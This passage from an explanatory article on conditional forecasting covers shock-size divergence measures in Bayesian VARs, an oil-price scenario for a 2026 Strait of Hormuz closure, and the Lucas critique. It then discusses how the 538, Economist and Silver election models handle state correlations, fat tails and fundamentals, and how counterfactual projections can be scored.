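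Since few readers have a feeling for a divergence of 5.6, Antolin-Diaz and colleagues translate it into the bias of a coin. With d shocks over the forecast period, the coin's chance of heads is

κ = ½(1 + √(1 − e^(−2KL/d))).

The value is near 0.5 when the shocks look much like ordinary ones and near 1 when they do not. The two-year interest rate of 1%, produced by policy alone, scored 0.83 with the usual uncertainty. A second scenario, which required inflation to make up over five years for having fallen a cumulative 4% short of the Fed's 2% target, scored 0.73. That scenario fixed only average inflation, so the forecast could follow the least unusual path to that average.

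Leaving out the uncertainty seriously distorts forecasts of risk. In the baseline, output had a 26% chance of shrinking on average in the third year. With the interest rate path certain and all non-policy shocks set to zero, the 1% scenario cut this chance to 0.4%, which would make low interest rates look like nearly complete protection against recession. Restoring the usual uncertainty brought the chance back to 26%.

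### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The 2026 Iran war led to a scenario with a known cause. The Strait of Hormuz was closed to shipping, and economists wanted to know how higher oil prices would affect the US economy. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer fitted a VAR with 19 quarters of lags to 37 quarterly series from 1965 to the end of 2025, and forecast the next five years. They split the surprises into ten structural shocks, including demand, monetary policy, technology and the oil price, plus a separate disturbance for each series. To help identify the oil price shock, they used an existing measure of news about oil supply and let that measure respond only to that shock.

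They took three oil price paths from a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper by Kilian and colleagues, which match closures of increasing length. All three begin with the same jump in the first quarter of 2026. In the moderate path the price then starts to fall, in the adverse path it rises for one more quarter, and in the severe path for two. After a year all three are back at a level somewhat above the prewar price. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer imposed the paths as soft restrictions with the model's own variance and compared three assumptions about the cause:

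| | Cause unspecified | Ten structural shocks, no series-specific disturbances | Oil price shock alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price shock in the first quarter (standard deviations) | 1.8–1.9 | 3.4–3.5 | about 6 |
| Divergence, moderate to severe path | 6.5–11.2 | 13.1–22.7 | 25.7–45.7 |
| Peak inflation, compared with the baseline | 0.5–1.5 points higher | about twice that | between the other two |
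| Growth after the jump, compared with the baseline | higher | higher | up to about 1 point lower |
| Peak rise in the federal funds rate | 0.33–0.59 points | 0.61–1.04 points | 0.15–0.26 points |

If the cause of the oil price rise is unspecified, the forecast combines an oil price shock with a boom in demand, because oil prices have usually risen this way. Under the first two assumptions, GDP growth peaks between 1 and 2.5 points above the baseline. A government that used either forecast to plan for the closure of a major shipping route would therefore prepare for faster growth.

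The third column fits the event best. In the severe path, inflation peaks at 5%, about two percentage points above the baseline, and growth slows moderately. Median growth stays positive, with lows of 1.3% to 1.5%, but the risk of a worse outcome rises. The fifth percentile of growth never drops below −1.3% in the baseline, but it falls to between −1.5% and −3.2% across the scenarios and assumptions. With the oil price shock alone, the chance of a contraction is more than one in four in both the adverse and the severe scenario.

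Inflation is lower in the third column than in the second because the second adds a demand boom to the oil shock. It is lower still in the first because of the series-specific disturbances. The oil price's own disturbance, which has no economic interpretation and little effect on anything else, supplies 2.3 standard deviations of the initial jump. In a fourth version, Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer blocked the other nine structural shocks but left these disturbances free, and peak inflation rose by only 0.3 to 0.8 points. This version had a lower divergence than the second column even though it treats a war mostly as a quirk of the oil price series, so a low divergence doesn't make a scenario a good description of the event.

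The size of the required shocks follows from the 1/s rule. The oil price shock accounts for about 30% of the variance of surprises in the oil price, so producing the oil price path with this shock alone should take a shock about 3.3 times as large as conditioning implies. Multiplying 1.85 by 3.3 gives 6.1, close to the reported 6.

A six-standard-deviation shock is far outside ordinary experience, but the coin measure gives it a mild score. All the scenarios score between 0.56 and 0.65, compared with 0.83 for the Fed scenario. The scores are low mainly because the formula spreads the divergence over all d = 940 shocks in the model (47 in each of 20 quarters). Stopping the forecast after ten quarters would leave the divergence of the severe path unchanged but raise its score from 0.65 to 0.71. The raw divergence is more informative here. A single shock of size δ has a divergence of δ²/2, so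 the severe path's divergence of 45.7 is equivalent to one shock of √(2 × 45.7), or nearly 10 standard deviations. For the moderate path with an unspecified cause, the equivalent shock is 3.6 standard deviations.

Conditioning on an oil price path does not always produce a boom. Chan and colleagues (2026) imposed the adverse and severe paths on a different VAR, which had 25 monthly series, without specifying the cause. In the severe scenario, monthly inflation rose by up to 0.5 points, industrial production was about 0.1% lower after a year, and the probability of a recession rose by at most five points. The two models differ in their data, lags and treatment of volatility, so it is hard to say which difference explains the different results. Both forecasts describe what has usually accompanied expensive oil rather than estimating the effects of a blockade.

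### The Lucas critique and modest interventions

Even a correct split into causes may not be enough. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people base their decisions on the policy they expect. Suppose a central bank has always raised interest rates when inflation rose. Firms have set their prices expecting this, so the coefficients of a VAR fitted to those years reflect that expectation. If the bank announced that it would no longer react, firms would set prices differently and the old coefficients would be wrong.

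Leeper and Zha replied in 2003 that some interventions are too modest to change expectations. If a scenario requires only policy shocks of the usual size, people have little reason to conclude that the policy has changed, and the estimated relationships should still hold. But if it required a long series of unusually large shocks in one direction, people would notice and adapt. Leeper and Zha measured modesty by comparing the required policy shocks with their typical size. The divergence extends this comparison to scenarios with several kinds of shock.

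Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer provide a useful application. They asked what would happen in the severe oil scenario if the Fed raised interest rates by more than its usual reaction:

| Extra rise in the federal funds rate | Policy shock required (standard deviations) | Quarters with a shock this large, 1969–2025 | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 1.6 | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.50 points | 3.1 | 1.0% | none |
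| 0.75 points | 4.7 | 0.3% | none |

The quarter-point rise counts as modest. It lowers inflation by at most 0.12 points and initially reduces growth by about half a point. The three-quarter-point rise would lower peak inflation by less than half a point and push growth slightly below zero at first, but this estimate assumes that people would respond to an action unprecedented since 1990 as they did to much smaller ones. Effects in a linear model are proportional to the size of the rise, so the forecast itself does not show that the estimate for the larger rise is less reliable.

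Deciding whether a policy change is modest takes judgment as well as a measure of its size. A small change that a central bank announces as a permanent new rule could alter expectations more than a large one-time surprise. The comparison also covers only the policy shock. The same scenario contains an oil price shock of six standard deviations, and households and firms might well respond differently to a closed strait than they did to ordinary oil news.

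The main alternative is a theoretical model that represents expectations explicitly, so that they can change with the policy, but its results depend on the theory. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues used their VAR and a standard model of this kind to estimate what would have happened if the Fed had delayed its 2004 rate increases by a year. The results were very similar when the delay came as a surprise. They differed more when the Fed announced it in advance, because such theoretical models tend to produce unrealistically large responses to announcements, especially announcements about policy further in the future.

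### When effects are not proportional

The models so far are linear, so doubling a shock doubles its effects and reversing it reverses them. *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (Pfarrhofer and Stelzer, 2025) does not assume linearity. Its model predicts each series by adding up the outputs of 250 small decision trees. The trees split past data at thresholds, so they can represent an economy that behaves differently in a crisis.

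The conditional formula does not work for a nonlinear model, because the average outcome differs from the outcome that average shocks would produce. If damage equals the square of financial stress, and stress is equally likely to be 0 or 2, average damage is 2, but the average stress of 1 would cause damage of only 1. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer therefore simulate forward one quarter at a time and impose each restriction in the quarter it applies to. This leaves out the effect of later restrictions on earlier quarters. In tests on simulated linear data, where the exact answer was available, the omission made almost no difference when shocks faded at a moderate rate but caused some visible errors when they were very persistent.

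To study financial stress, they fitted the model to data up to the end of 2017 and set an index of financial conditions to three different levels in the first quarter of 2018. The fifth percentile of GDP growth was about −5% with the index one standard deviation high, −10% at three (comparable to the global financial crisis) and −20% at six. The upper end of the distribution hardly moved. In a linear VAR with normal errors and constant variance, the same restriction would shift both ends equally, so a forecaster using one would underestimate how much stress widens the range of outcomes.

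The direction of a large financial shock also mattered. Harmful and beneficial shocks of one standard deviation had roughly equal and opposite effects, but at three standard deviations the harmful shock reduced employment by almost twice as much as the beneficial one raised it. The effects of harmful shocks were nearly proportional to their size, so a linear model fitted mostly to small shocks would not necessarily be far off for a large harmful one.

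Whether a model treats past crises as information or as noise can affect its forecast more than whether it is linear. Under the Fed's severe stress-test scenario for 2024, forecasts from a linear VAR and one version of the tree model both had industrial production falling by about 10%. A second version of the tree model, which allowed the size of the errors to vary and treated several extreme past quarters as noise, had it falling by only about 6%.

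Even in a linear model, a probability such as a candidate's chance of winning can respond nonlinearly. In the 2026 VAR by Chan and colleagues, tripling a shock to financial conditions roughly tripled its effect on production and employment. But both shocks raised the probability of a recession by a similar amount at first, because it cannot exceed 100%. The larger shock mainly kept that probability high for longer.

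### Learning about a candidate and replacing one

The two readings of an oil price path have close counterparts in election forecasts. Imagine a candidate who needs both Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and 100 draws in which the results are as follows:

| | Wins Wisconsin | Loses Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Wins Pennsylvania | 20 | 10 |
| Loses Pennsylvania | 10 | 60 |

The candidate's baseline chance of winning the election is 20%. Among the 30 draws in which the candidate wins Pennsylvania, the candidate wins the election in 20, or 67%, because a win in Pennsylvania is a sign of strength in Wisconsin too. To estimate the effect of a local effort that guaranteed victory in Pennsylvania, the forecaster should instead keep all 100 draws, change the Pennsylvania result to a win in each, and leave the Wisconsin results alone. The candidate then wins the election in the 30 draws with a Wisconsin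 win, so the effort raises the chance by 10 percentage points. A campaign that mistook the conditional forecast for the effect of the effort would expect a gain of 47 points.

Changing the draws this way is simple, but it requires assuming that the effort affects only Pennsylvania. If its advertisements also reached voters in Wisconsin, the forecaster would have to add an estimate of that effect from another source.

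A nominee's lead is a similar case. Suppose a party's presidential result can differ from the forecast because of the national mood (standard deviation 2 points) or the nominee's own appeal (standard deviation 1.5 points). The party's Senate candidates gain the full benefit of a better mood but only a fifth of the benefit of a more appealing nominee. If we learn that the nominee is running 2 points ahead of the forecast, the mood probably accounts for 1.28 points and the nominee's appeal for 0.72. The Senate candidates should then do about 1.4 points better than forecast. If the party instead replaces the nominee with someone 2 points more appealing, the mood doesn't change and the Senate candidates gain 0.4 points.

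Presidential results again show only the sum of mood and appeal, so a different division between the two could fit the same results, just as different shocks could fit the same oil prices. Few past elections had a change of nominee without a change of mood. The Lucas critique also applies, because replacing the nominee would lead the opposing campaign to change its message, and a replacement in the middle of a campaign has too little precedent to count as a modest change.

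Polls that ask the same people about both possible nominees come closer to isolating the nominee's appeal. The national mood and many of the poll's errors are the same for both questions, so they largely cancel in the difference between the two results. But voters' opinions of the alternative might change once that person was actually running.

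## What published election forecasts showed

Since 2020, forecasters have published enough of their simulations for outsiders to run scenarios themselves. That year, readers found strange answers in the two best-known models of the presidential race, from The Economist and FiveThirtyEight (later called 538), the site Silver founded and ran until 2023. In 2024, the debate shifted to the fundamentals in 538's model. Filtering the draws did not help with these, because every draw depended on the same fundamentals.

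### Letting readers pick the winners

FiveThirtyEight's 2020 interactive used the site's 40,000 simulations to show how the odds of the whole election changed when readers picked a winner in one or more states. According to FlowingData's *Using the FiveThirtyEight model, see how the election odds shift*, the odds barely moved if Trump won a very red state or Biden a very blue one, but changed sharply after an upset. In September 2024, Brown, Marriner and colleagues offered a similar tool for Harris and Trump in *Customize our 2024 presidential election forecast*. McCartan's 2020 explorer also let readers specify how much a candidate won by.

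All of these tools condition on results by filtering or reweighting draws. They share the weakness that the results that change the odds most are often the least likely to occur, so readers who select them learn mostly about elections that will almost certainly not happen.

Fernholz and Fernholz, in *2020 Election Scenario Explorer*, offered a partial remedy. Beside each state they listed how much its result should reduce the uncertainty on average, measured by variance and by entropy (another measure of unpredictability). The idea is easiest to see for a single yes-or-no outcome. If a condition has probability q, and the outcome's chance differs by d depending on whether the condition holds, then learning the answer reduces the outcome's variance by an average of

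q(1 − q)d².

An upset can have a large d, but its q is so small that the product is usually small too.

### What happened when Trump won New Jersey

One of the maps on FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast page had Trump winning New Jersey and losing every other state. In late October a reader found the file with all 40,000 simulations, and Gelman, in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*, filtered it. Trump won New Jersey in about 1% of the draws, and in those draws he did worse than usual in some of his safest states:

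| | Trump's chance overall | Trump's chance if he wins New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 28% | 79% |
| Pennsylvania | 13% | 39% |
| North Carolina | 33% | 42% |
| Ohio | 56% | 53% |
| Alaska | 80% | 58% |
| Mississippi | 90% | 76% |
| West Virginia | 99% | 78% |

One percent of 40,000 draws is about 400, so the standard error of Alaska's 58% is about 2.5 points, too small for simulation noise to explain the fall from 80%.

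Gelman had suspected that FiveThirtyEight was adding a separate, wide-tailed error to each state. Most New Jersey upsets would then come from that state's own error and reveal little about other states. This could explain why Trump won Pennsylvania in only 39% of the draws with a New Jersey upset. The two states' vote shares had a correlation of 0.43, so if Trump did 10 points better than expected in New Jersey, he should have gained about 4.3 points in Pennsylvania, enough to take him from 47% to a narrow lead. The plot of the draws showed a clear correlation in the middle that disappeared at the extremes.

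Separate errors can weaken the link between two states until a surprise Trump win in New Jersey leaves his chance in Alaska at its usual 80%, though they cannot push it lower. For it to fall, the two states have to move in opposite directions, at least in extreme elections. Gelman found other pairs of states that did so even on average, such as Washington and Mississippi, which had a correlation of −0.42. Trump had a 90% chance of winning Mississippi if he lost Washington and a 31% chance if he won Washington.

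The forecast was uncertain because the polls might be wrong and opinion might shift before the election. Gelman argued that a large error from either source would probably help the same candidate in both Mississippi and Washington, even though the two states are politically very different. He acknowledged that the 2016 polls had missed in different directions in different states. He guessed that FiveThirtyEight had calculated correlations from a list of state characteristics without checking what those correlations implied.

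Silver replied that the correlations came from microdata (records of individual voters) and that the criticisms were "more debatable than wrong." He also thought the approach was "directionally" right. Gelman answered that the direction was wrong, because news of a Trump win in New Jersey should raise his chance of winning Alaska.

Silver's later work suggests how sensible-looking ingredients could produce such a result. Silver, in *FLIPR midterms model methodology*, describes a 2026 model for congressional and governors' races in which a party can beat its forecast among some groups of voters and fall short among others. Suppose that the 2020 model did something similar, with two kinds of error: one that shifts every state equally, and one that helps Trump in states like Mississippi and hurts him by the same amount in states like Washington. If their variances are N and D, the correlation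 between the two states is

(N − D)/(N + D).

A correlation of −0.42 requires D to be about 2.4 times N, which means that errors that divide the states would be much larger than errors they share. Letting demographic groups move separately is reasonable, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the history of national polling misses.

Low correlations between states also mean that a forecaster must make each state's result more uncertain to keep the same national uncertainty. With many states of similar size, each with a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ with the others, the national vote has a standard deviation of about s√ρ, because separate errors cancel out. For a national standard deviation of 2.5 points, s must be 2.8 points if ρ is 0.8, but 4.0 points if ρ is 0.4. In a state where Biden is forecast to get 40% of the vote, his chance of winning is about 1 in 6,000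 in the first case and 1 in 175 in the second. Gelman thought this was why FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 2% chance in Alabama.

None of this affected the headline forecast much, as Gelman later conceded in *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*. This is because, by the variance formula, knowing New Jersey's result would remove less than 1% of the variance in who wins Pennsylvania, while knowing Wisconsin's would remove about a third. Trump's chance of winning Pennsylvania was 61% if he won Wisconsin and 6% if he lost it, which Gelman found reasonable.

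Adam Pearce compared all the correlations between states in the two models, and they mostly agreed, according to FlowingData's *Comparing correlation in the FiveThirtyEight and Economist election forecasts* (2020). The main exceptions were the correlations between a group of states including Washington and a group including Mississippi, which were negative in FiveThirtyEight's model. The models also differed on Hawaii, whose correlation with Washington and Oregon was about 0.7 in FiveThirtyEight's model and 0.2 in The Economist's, possibly because The Economist didn't treat states in the same region as linked.

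### What happened when Biden won Ohio

The Economist's model had the opposite problem. About a month before the 2020 election, a reader counted 13,789 simulations out of 40,000 in which Biden won Ohio, and he won the presidency in all of them. In response to this complaint, Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman examined their own draws in *How to think about extremely unlikely events*.

Much of the result made sense to them. Ohio was well to the right of the country, so a Biden win there usually meant a national landslide. In the draws where he won Ohio, he got about 56% of the national two-party vote, with a 95% interval from 53% to 58%. In draws where Ohio was roughly tied, he still got about 54% nationally and had more than a 97.5% chance of winning the election.

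Trump won the election in none of the 13,789 draws in which he lost Ohio, so the model put his chance after losing the state below about 1 in 4,600. For Trump to win without Ohio, polling errors and late swings would have to favor Biden there and Trump in most of the other close states. That would be unusual, but not so unusual that anyone could put the odds at thousands to one. Morris and colleagues traced the result to high correlations between states (Ohio's were the highest on average) and normally distributed errors, which make extreme departures very rare.

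A commenter also suggested that Pennsylvania might disqualify large numbers of mail ballots while Ohio did not. No draw could include this, because the model predicted how people intended to vote. A 100% chance of victory given a Biden win in Ohio is therefore also conditional on a normal count.

The model's critics and its makers both repeatedly raised concerns about the tails of its forecasts. *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, written when the model gave Biden more than a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, lists the shape of the national vote's tails as its first concern. The day before the election, *What's with that claim that Biden has a 96% chance of winning* (2020) acknowledged that the model "was not designed to make sense in the tails".

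### Why tails and correlations matter together

A small model can reproduce the main patterns. Suppose a candidate's surprise in one state is the sum of a national error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a local error with a standard deviation of 1.5. Now allow a rare huge error: 1% of the time, one of the two has a standard deviation of 8 points instead. The table shows how far we should expect the candidate to beat the forecast nationally after a surprise in that state:

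| Where the rare huge errors occur | After a 4-point surprise | After a 12-point surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.9 points | 8.8 points |
| In the state alone | 2.9 points | 2.2 points |
| In the whole country | 2.9 points | 11.2 points |

The three versions are indistinguishable after ordinary surprises but disagree completely after a 12-point surprise. If huge errors are local, a 12-point surprise is probably a fluke and predicts a smaller national shift than the 4-point surprise did. New Jersey and Pennsylvania show this pattern. A correlation calculated from all the draws doesn't reveal the problem because nearly all of them lie in the middle of the distribution.

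The first row is closer to The Economist's model. The expected national result rises in proportion to the surprise, and the remaining uncertainty is 1.3 points regardless of the surprise's size. With correlations as high as Ohio's, that leaves almost no room for a state to move independently of the national result.

Morris and colleagues recommended putting any fat tails in the national error, because Biden would be unlikely to win Alabama without also doing unexpectedly well in other states. This would make landslides more likely and keep the forecasts conditional on them sensible. It would help little with the Ohio result, which requires a state to depart from the rest of the country. That result also requires somewhat larger local errors, but not so large that the model attributes every upset to local error alone.

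This balance is difficult to get right by adjusting a finished model. *Some challenges with existing election forecasting methods* (2023) argues that fudge factors make it hard to add uncertainty without distorting the correlations between states. The same post criticizes The Economist's 2020 model for not being robust to errors in its own assumptions, and the model's developers had to overhaul it during the campaign. By 2026, Silver had also reduced the fat tails in his midterm model and separated national, demographic, statewide and single-race errors.

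### The dispute over 538's fundamentals

Silver kept the rights to his model when he left 538, and by 2024 he was running it at his own site, Silver Bulletin. ABC News, which owned 538, had hired Morris from The Economist to build a new model for 538.

After Biden's debate with Trump on 27 June, the forecasts diverged. Roeder (2024), in *When forecasters see things differently*, reports that in mid-July Trump's chances were 51% at 538, 73% at Silver Bulletin and 83% at The Economist. On 16 July Biden won 526 of 538's 1,000 simulations, his best showing since May, according to Decision Desk HQ's *Biden's odds best since May in new 538 model*. Biden's allies, including his former chief of staff Ron Klain, cited 538's forecast as a reason for him to stay in the race.

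Gelman (2024), in *Polling averages and political forecasts*, calculated Trump's share of the two-party vote in the polling averages published by 538 and The Economist. One was 51.6% and the other 51.3%, so the polls were not the source of the disagreement.

Silver, in *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*, worked backward from the published numbers. His own model had Biden losing the national vote by 2.0 points in the polls and winning it by 2.5 points according to the fundamentals. With weights of 70% and 30%, this put Biden about 0.6 points behind. At 538, the polls component had Trump ahead by 1.9 points and the fundamentals had Biden ahead by 3.3, yet the combined forecast had Biden ahead by 2.6. The weight w on the fundamentals must therefore satisfy

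3.3w − 1.9(1 − w) = 2.6,

which gives 87%. (Silver rounded it to 85%.) This seemed backward to him, because 538's own chart showed much more uncertainty about the fundamentals than about the polls. Its 95% range for the fundamentals alone went from roughly Trump by 20 to Biden by 30.

In Wisconsin, the polls component had Trump ahead by 2.7 points and the fundamentals had Biden ahead by 0.2. The full forecast had Biden ahead by 1.3, a lead that no weighted average of the two components could produce.

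A commenter under Gelman's second post on the dispute suggested an explanation that works well with Silver's figures. Split each Wisconsin number into the national margin and the state's position relative to the nation:

| | National margin | Wisconsin relative to the nation | Wisconsin margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | Trump by 1.9 | 0.8 points more Republican | Trump by 2.7 |
| Fundamentals | Biden by 3.3 | 3.1 points more Republican | Biden by 0.2 |
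| Full forecast | Biden by 2.6 | 1.3 points more Republican | Biden by 1.3 |

The forecast's national margin came mostly from the fundamentals, but they had a weight of only about 22% in its estimate of Wisconsin's position relative to the nation. Each column is a weighted average of the two sources, even though the sum of the columns falls outside the range between them. Lock and Gelman's older model had the same pattern, in which polls determined the order of the states long before they determined the national vote. The Wisconsin forecast was therefore not necessarily the result of a bug, though the 87% is harder to defend.

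### How much did the fundamentals matter?

Silver had two complaints about the fundamentals. He thought that 538 gave Biden too much credit for being the incumbent, and that it trusted the fundamentals too much. His own numbers make it possible to estimate how much each contributed, keeping 538's polls and changing one thing at a time:

| | 538's fundamentals (Biden by 3.3) | Silver's fundamentals (Biden by 2.5) |
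|---|---|---|
| Weight of 87% | Biden by 2.6 | Biden by 1.9 |
| Weight of 30% | Trump by 0.3 | Trump by 0.6 |

Replacing the fundamentals moves the forecast by 0.7 points, compared with 2.9 points for replacing the weight. Gelman also concluded that the complaint about the fundamentals was "not such a big deal".

Gelman questioned the idea of a weight on the fundamentals, because no one at 538 had chosen one. The influence of the fundamentals results from other assumptions, chiefly how far the polls might move before November and how far the final polls might miss. The forecasters disagreed mainly about how far the polls might move. 538 allowed for swings like those of 1988, when Michael Dukakis led George H. W. Bush by a wide margin and then lost decisively. The Economist and Silver assumed that opinion in a polarized country would move much less. Gelman declined to say who was right. He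 pointed out that 52% in the polls did not justify giving Dukakis a 75% chance in 1988, but also that the country had since become far more polarized.

538 defended its forecast by citing this uncertainty. Morris said that the model put "a healthy amount of weight" on economic and political indicators, which pointed to a Biden win by about three points. *The only place Biden is winning* (Tani, 2024) also cites an anonymous source, supplied by ABC News, who said that polls had historically moved by seven or eight points between early summer and the election, and that the chosen model had done best in tests on past elections.

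Silver objected that 538 had measured this movement from state polls going back to 1948. State polls are sparse and noisy, so some of the apparent movement was sampling error, and voters in earlier decades changed their minds more. He pointed out that, as a result, 538 gave Biden a 14% chance of winning the popular vote by ten points or more, compared with Silver's own 1.4%, and that its 95% range for Pennsylvania covered 35 points. The Pennsylvania complaint amused Gelman because Silver's own range for Florida had covered 32 points in August 2020.

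### What an alternative run would have answered

538 had in fact already published one. On 4 July, Morris (2024), in *Would Kamala Harris be a stronger candidate than Biden*, ran the model with each Democrat, both with and without the fundamentals:

| | Biden's chance | Harris's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Polls only | 35% | 38% |
| Full model | 48% | 31% |

Two weeks before the dispute peaked, the figures in the Biden column were enough to answer its main question. 538's forecast gave Biden a 48% chance with the fundamentals and 35% without them, and the second figure was not far from Silver's 28% in mid-July. Anyone who saw both 538 figures would have known that the close race depended on the fundamentals, and that the forecast Klain cited reflected incumbency and the economy more than the polls.

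The Harris column is less clear. Morris attributed her drop from 38% to 31% in large part to incumbency, which added one point to Biden's national margin in the fundamentals. But one point seems too little to explain the 17-point gap between the two candidates' win probabilities in the full model. The 14% chance of a double-digit Biden win implies a standard deviation of about 7 points, so one point of margin would change the win probability by only about 6 percentage points. According to the article, Harris also faced a larger disadvantage in the Electoral College, so several inputs must have changed together. A run with Harris as the nominee and Biden's incumbency bonus left in place would have separated the effect of incumbency from that of the other inputs.

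A more useful test would have been to lower all the fundamentals by one point and see how far the forecast moved. The headline forecast reveals the fundamentals' influence only when they disagree with the polls, but this test reveals it in either case. According to 538, the problem was not apparent at the June launch because the fundamentals and the polls were still fairly close. It became visible in July, after the polls had moved and the forecast had not moved with them.

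One run with the swings of elections since 1948 and another with those of recent elections would have made the disagreement explicit to readers. Even a full set of such runs, though, would not have shown which assumption about swings was correct.

### The changes for Harris

When 538 relaunched its forecast on 23 August, Morris explained what had gone wrong. On 21 July, Trump led Pennsylvania's polls by 3.9 points, while the fundamentals put Biden ahead by one. By the usual formula, the fundamentals should have had 26% of the weight, which would put Trump ahead by 2.6 points. The model put him ahead by only 0.3, which implies that the fundamentals had 73% of the weight, roughly the share the polls should have had.

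The cause was how the model simulated changes in opinion between July and November. It drew correlated movements for three parties in 56 states and districts, using rigid correlations imported from the fundamentals model. The model had little data about those future movements apart from the fundamentals, so simulations that matched the fundamentals were much easier for the program to produce. Morris had tested the model on past elections, where it behaved as expected.

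The new version ran a polls forecast and a fundamentals forecast separately, with 10,000 simulations each, and then mixed the results. At the relaunch, 81% of the combined draws came from the polls forecast. Morris acknowledged that the combined forecast was more uncertain than a full Bayesian one would have been, and that it could no longer use one state's fundamentals to judge another state's polls. However, the new method let him say exactly how much weight the fundamentals received.

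This makes alternative fundamentals easy to try. In a mixture, a candidate's overall chance is simply

0.81 × (chance from polls) + 0.19 × (chance from fundamentals).

If a weaker economy lowered the fundamentals-only chance from 60% to 50%, the combined chance would fall by 1.9 percentage points. This can be calculated without simulating the polls again.

However, the results of picking state winners become harder to interpret. Suppose Harris wins some Republican state in 1% of the polls draws and 10% of the fundamentals draws, which are more spread out. If the mixture is 80% polls and 20% fundamentals, about 70% of the draws in which she wins that state come from the fundamentals. A reader who picks that upset then sees a forecast based mostly on the fundamentals model without knowing it.

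Silver changed much less. His model gave Biden 27% in its last run and Harris 38% in her first, rising to 43% a day later. The 11-point difference at the switch reflects more than the change of nominee, because other inputs had changed along with the polls. Of the nine factors that determined how much movement Silver expected, four now pointed to more uncertainty and two to less. Gelman had suggested treating the polls differently if Biden withdrew, by keeping the old ones but adding an error for the unknown effect of the new candidate.

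Later in the campaign, Silver did report how the fundamentals affected his forecast. In a passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Harris Leads But Could Still Lose*, he wrote that they pointed to a tied popular vote, had about 20% of the weight, and lowered Harris's projected margin by about 0.4 points. Readers can get most of what they would learn from an alternative run from a sentence like this.

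### Hypotheticals in the 2026 midterm forecasts

Morris's *Build Your Own Forecast of the 2026 Senate Elections* lets readers change the inputs to a forecast of the 35 seats on the ballot. Users set the national environment, meaning how far the year departs from what the fundamentals imply, and can add a candidate effect in any state. The tool then shows the map, the seat totals and each party's chance of a majority. Its predictions come from a regression on past Senate races that also accounts for how each state's last race differed from the national trend.

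The two controls correspond to the national mood and the nominee's appeal in the earlier example about replacing a candidate. Texas, for example, is about 11 points more Republican than the country by Silver's estimate. Suppose that Democrat James Talarico leads Republican Ken Paxton by two points in the polls there. The national environment and the candidate effect must then add up to 13 points in Talarico's favor. They could be 7 and 6 points, or the national environment could account for all 13. Only the second combination would put many other Republican seats in danger. A user of the tool has to choose between them, and so learns that polls of Texas alone can't show which is right.

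Morris labels the tool "not a live forecast". It uses no polls, so a two-point change in the environment has its full effect. In FiftyPlusOne's actual forecast, fundamentals typically account for about 40% of the House prediction by election day, with polls also contributing, so the same change would have a much smaller effect.

Silver's 2026 model let readers of the live forecast switch between three versions: Lite, based as far as possible on polls; Classic, which adds fundamentals; and Deluxe, the default, which also adds experts' ratings of each race. Comparing Lite with Classic comes close to answering the question left unanswered in July 2024. The comparison is imperfect because Lite also assumes more uncertainty and leaves out an expected shift in the national environment before November.

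Moving from Classic to Deluxe can introduce an unintended change into such a comparison. In early August the experts' ratings implied a national environment about two points in the Democrats' favor, compared with seven in Classic. Silver shifts the ratings to match Classic before using them, because he values the experts' ranking of races but not their view of the country. While auditing the code for 2026, he found that earlier versions had not fully removed this bias. At the ratings' usual weight of one-sixth, leaving in the whole five-point gap would have moved polled congressional races by about 0.8 points, and readers would have mistaken that shift for the experts' judgment of individual candidates.

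FiftyPlusOne presented its main hypotheticals as conditions, in a chart of House and Senate control at each national vote margin. It also ran its model on data from the same point in 2018. In both years the Democrats led by about six points in the polls and the model forecast 230 House seats for them, but their chance of a majority was 76% in 2018 and 85% in 2026. FiftyPlusOne attributes the difference mostly to the map, and also to lower uncertainty in a more polarized country. The forecast range narrowed from 201 to 264 seats in 2018 to 211 to 253 in 2026, which is enough by itself to produce a difference of about this size. But the map may be part of the reason the range narrowed, and separating the two effects would require running the model with one year's map and the other year's uncertainty.

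Other forecasts gave less information about scenarios. Split Ticket (2026) lists each scenario's probability in the baseline forecast, but not what else would happen under that scenario. When The Economist launched its midterm model in April, Segger (2026), in *Our prediction model for America's midterm elections*, reported a 19-in-20 chance of a Democratic House and suggested that Virginia's new district map might seal the Republicans' defeat. Running the same model with Virginia's old map would show how much the new map contributed to that probability.

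## Checking scenario predictions against what happened

A forecaster can score a baseline forecast once the result is known, but can score a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs. Trump lost New Jersey in 2020, so nobody can say how he would have done in Alaska if he had won New Jersey. Even when events resemble a scenario, they seldom match it exactly. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, imagine an airline that projects its earnings for travel growth of 2% and 5%, then sees growth of 3%.

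### Two errors in one comparison

If the airline compares its 2% projection with its actual earnings, the gap has two possible causes. Travel grew faster than in the scenario, and the model may also have misjudged how earnings respond to travel. Let M(x) be the model's prediction under condition x, and W(x) the outcome that would really follow from x. If s is the condition in the scenario and a the actual one, then

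M(s) − W(a) = [M(s) − W(s)] + [W(s) − W(a)].

The left side is the observed gap between the projection and the outcome. The first bracket is the model's error, and the second is the effect of the condition turning out differently from the scenario. Both brackets contain W(s), what the outcome would have been if the scenario had occurred, so neither can be observed directly.

The model's error and the error in the scenario's assumptions can cancel. Suppose a model projects 100,000 hospitalizations if 80% of people get vaccinated. Only 70% do, and there are exactly 100,000 hospitalizations, so the projection looks perfect. But if 80% vaccination would have led to 80,000 hospitalizations, the model's projection was 20,000 too high, and the shortfall in vaccination offset that error by adding 20,000 hospitalizations. Howerton and Lessler suggest adding the absolute values of the two errors, which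 gives 40,000 here instead of zero.

Rerunning the model with the actual 70% might not expose the problem either. A model in which vaccines do nothing would predict 100,000 hospitalizations at any level of vaccination. It would have no error at 70% but would be useless for deciding whether to vaccinate more people.

### Scoring the scenarios that came closest

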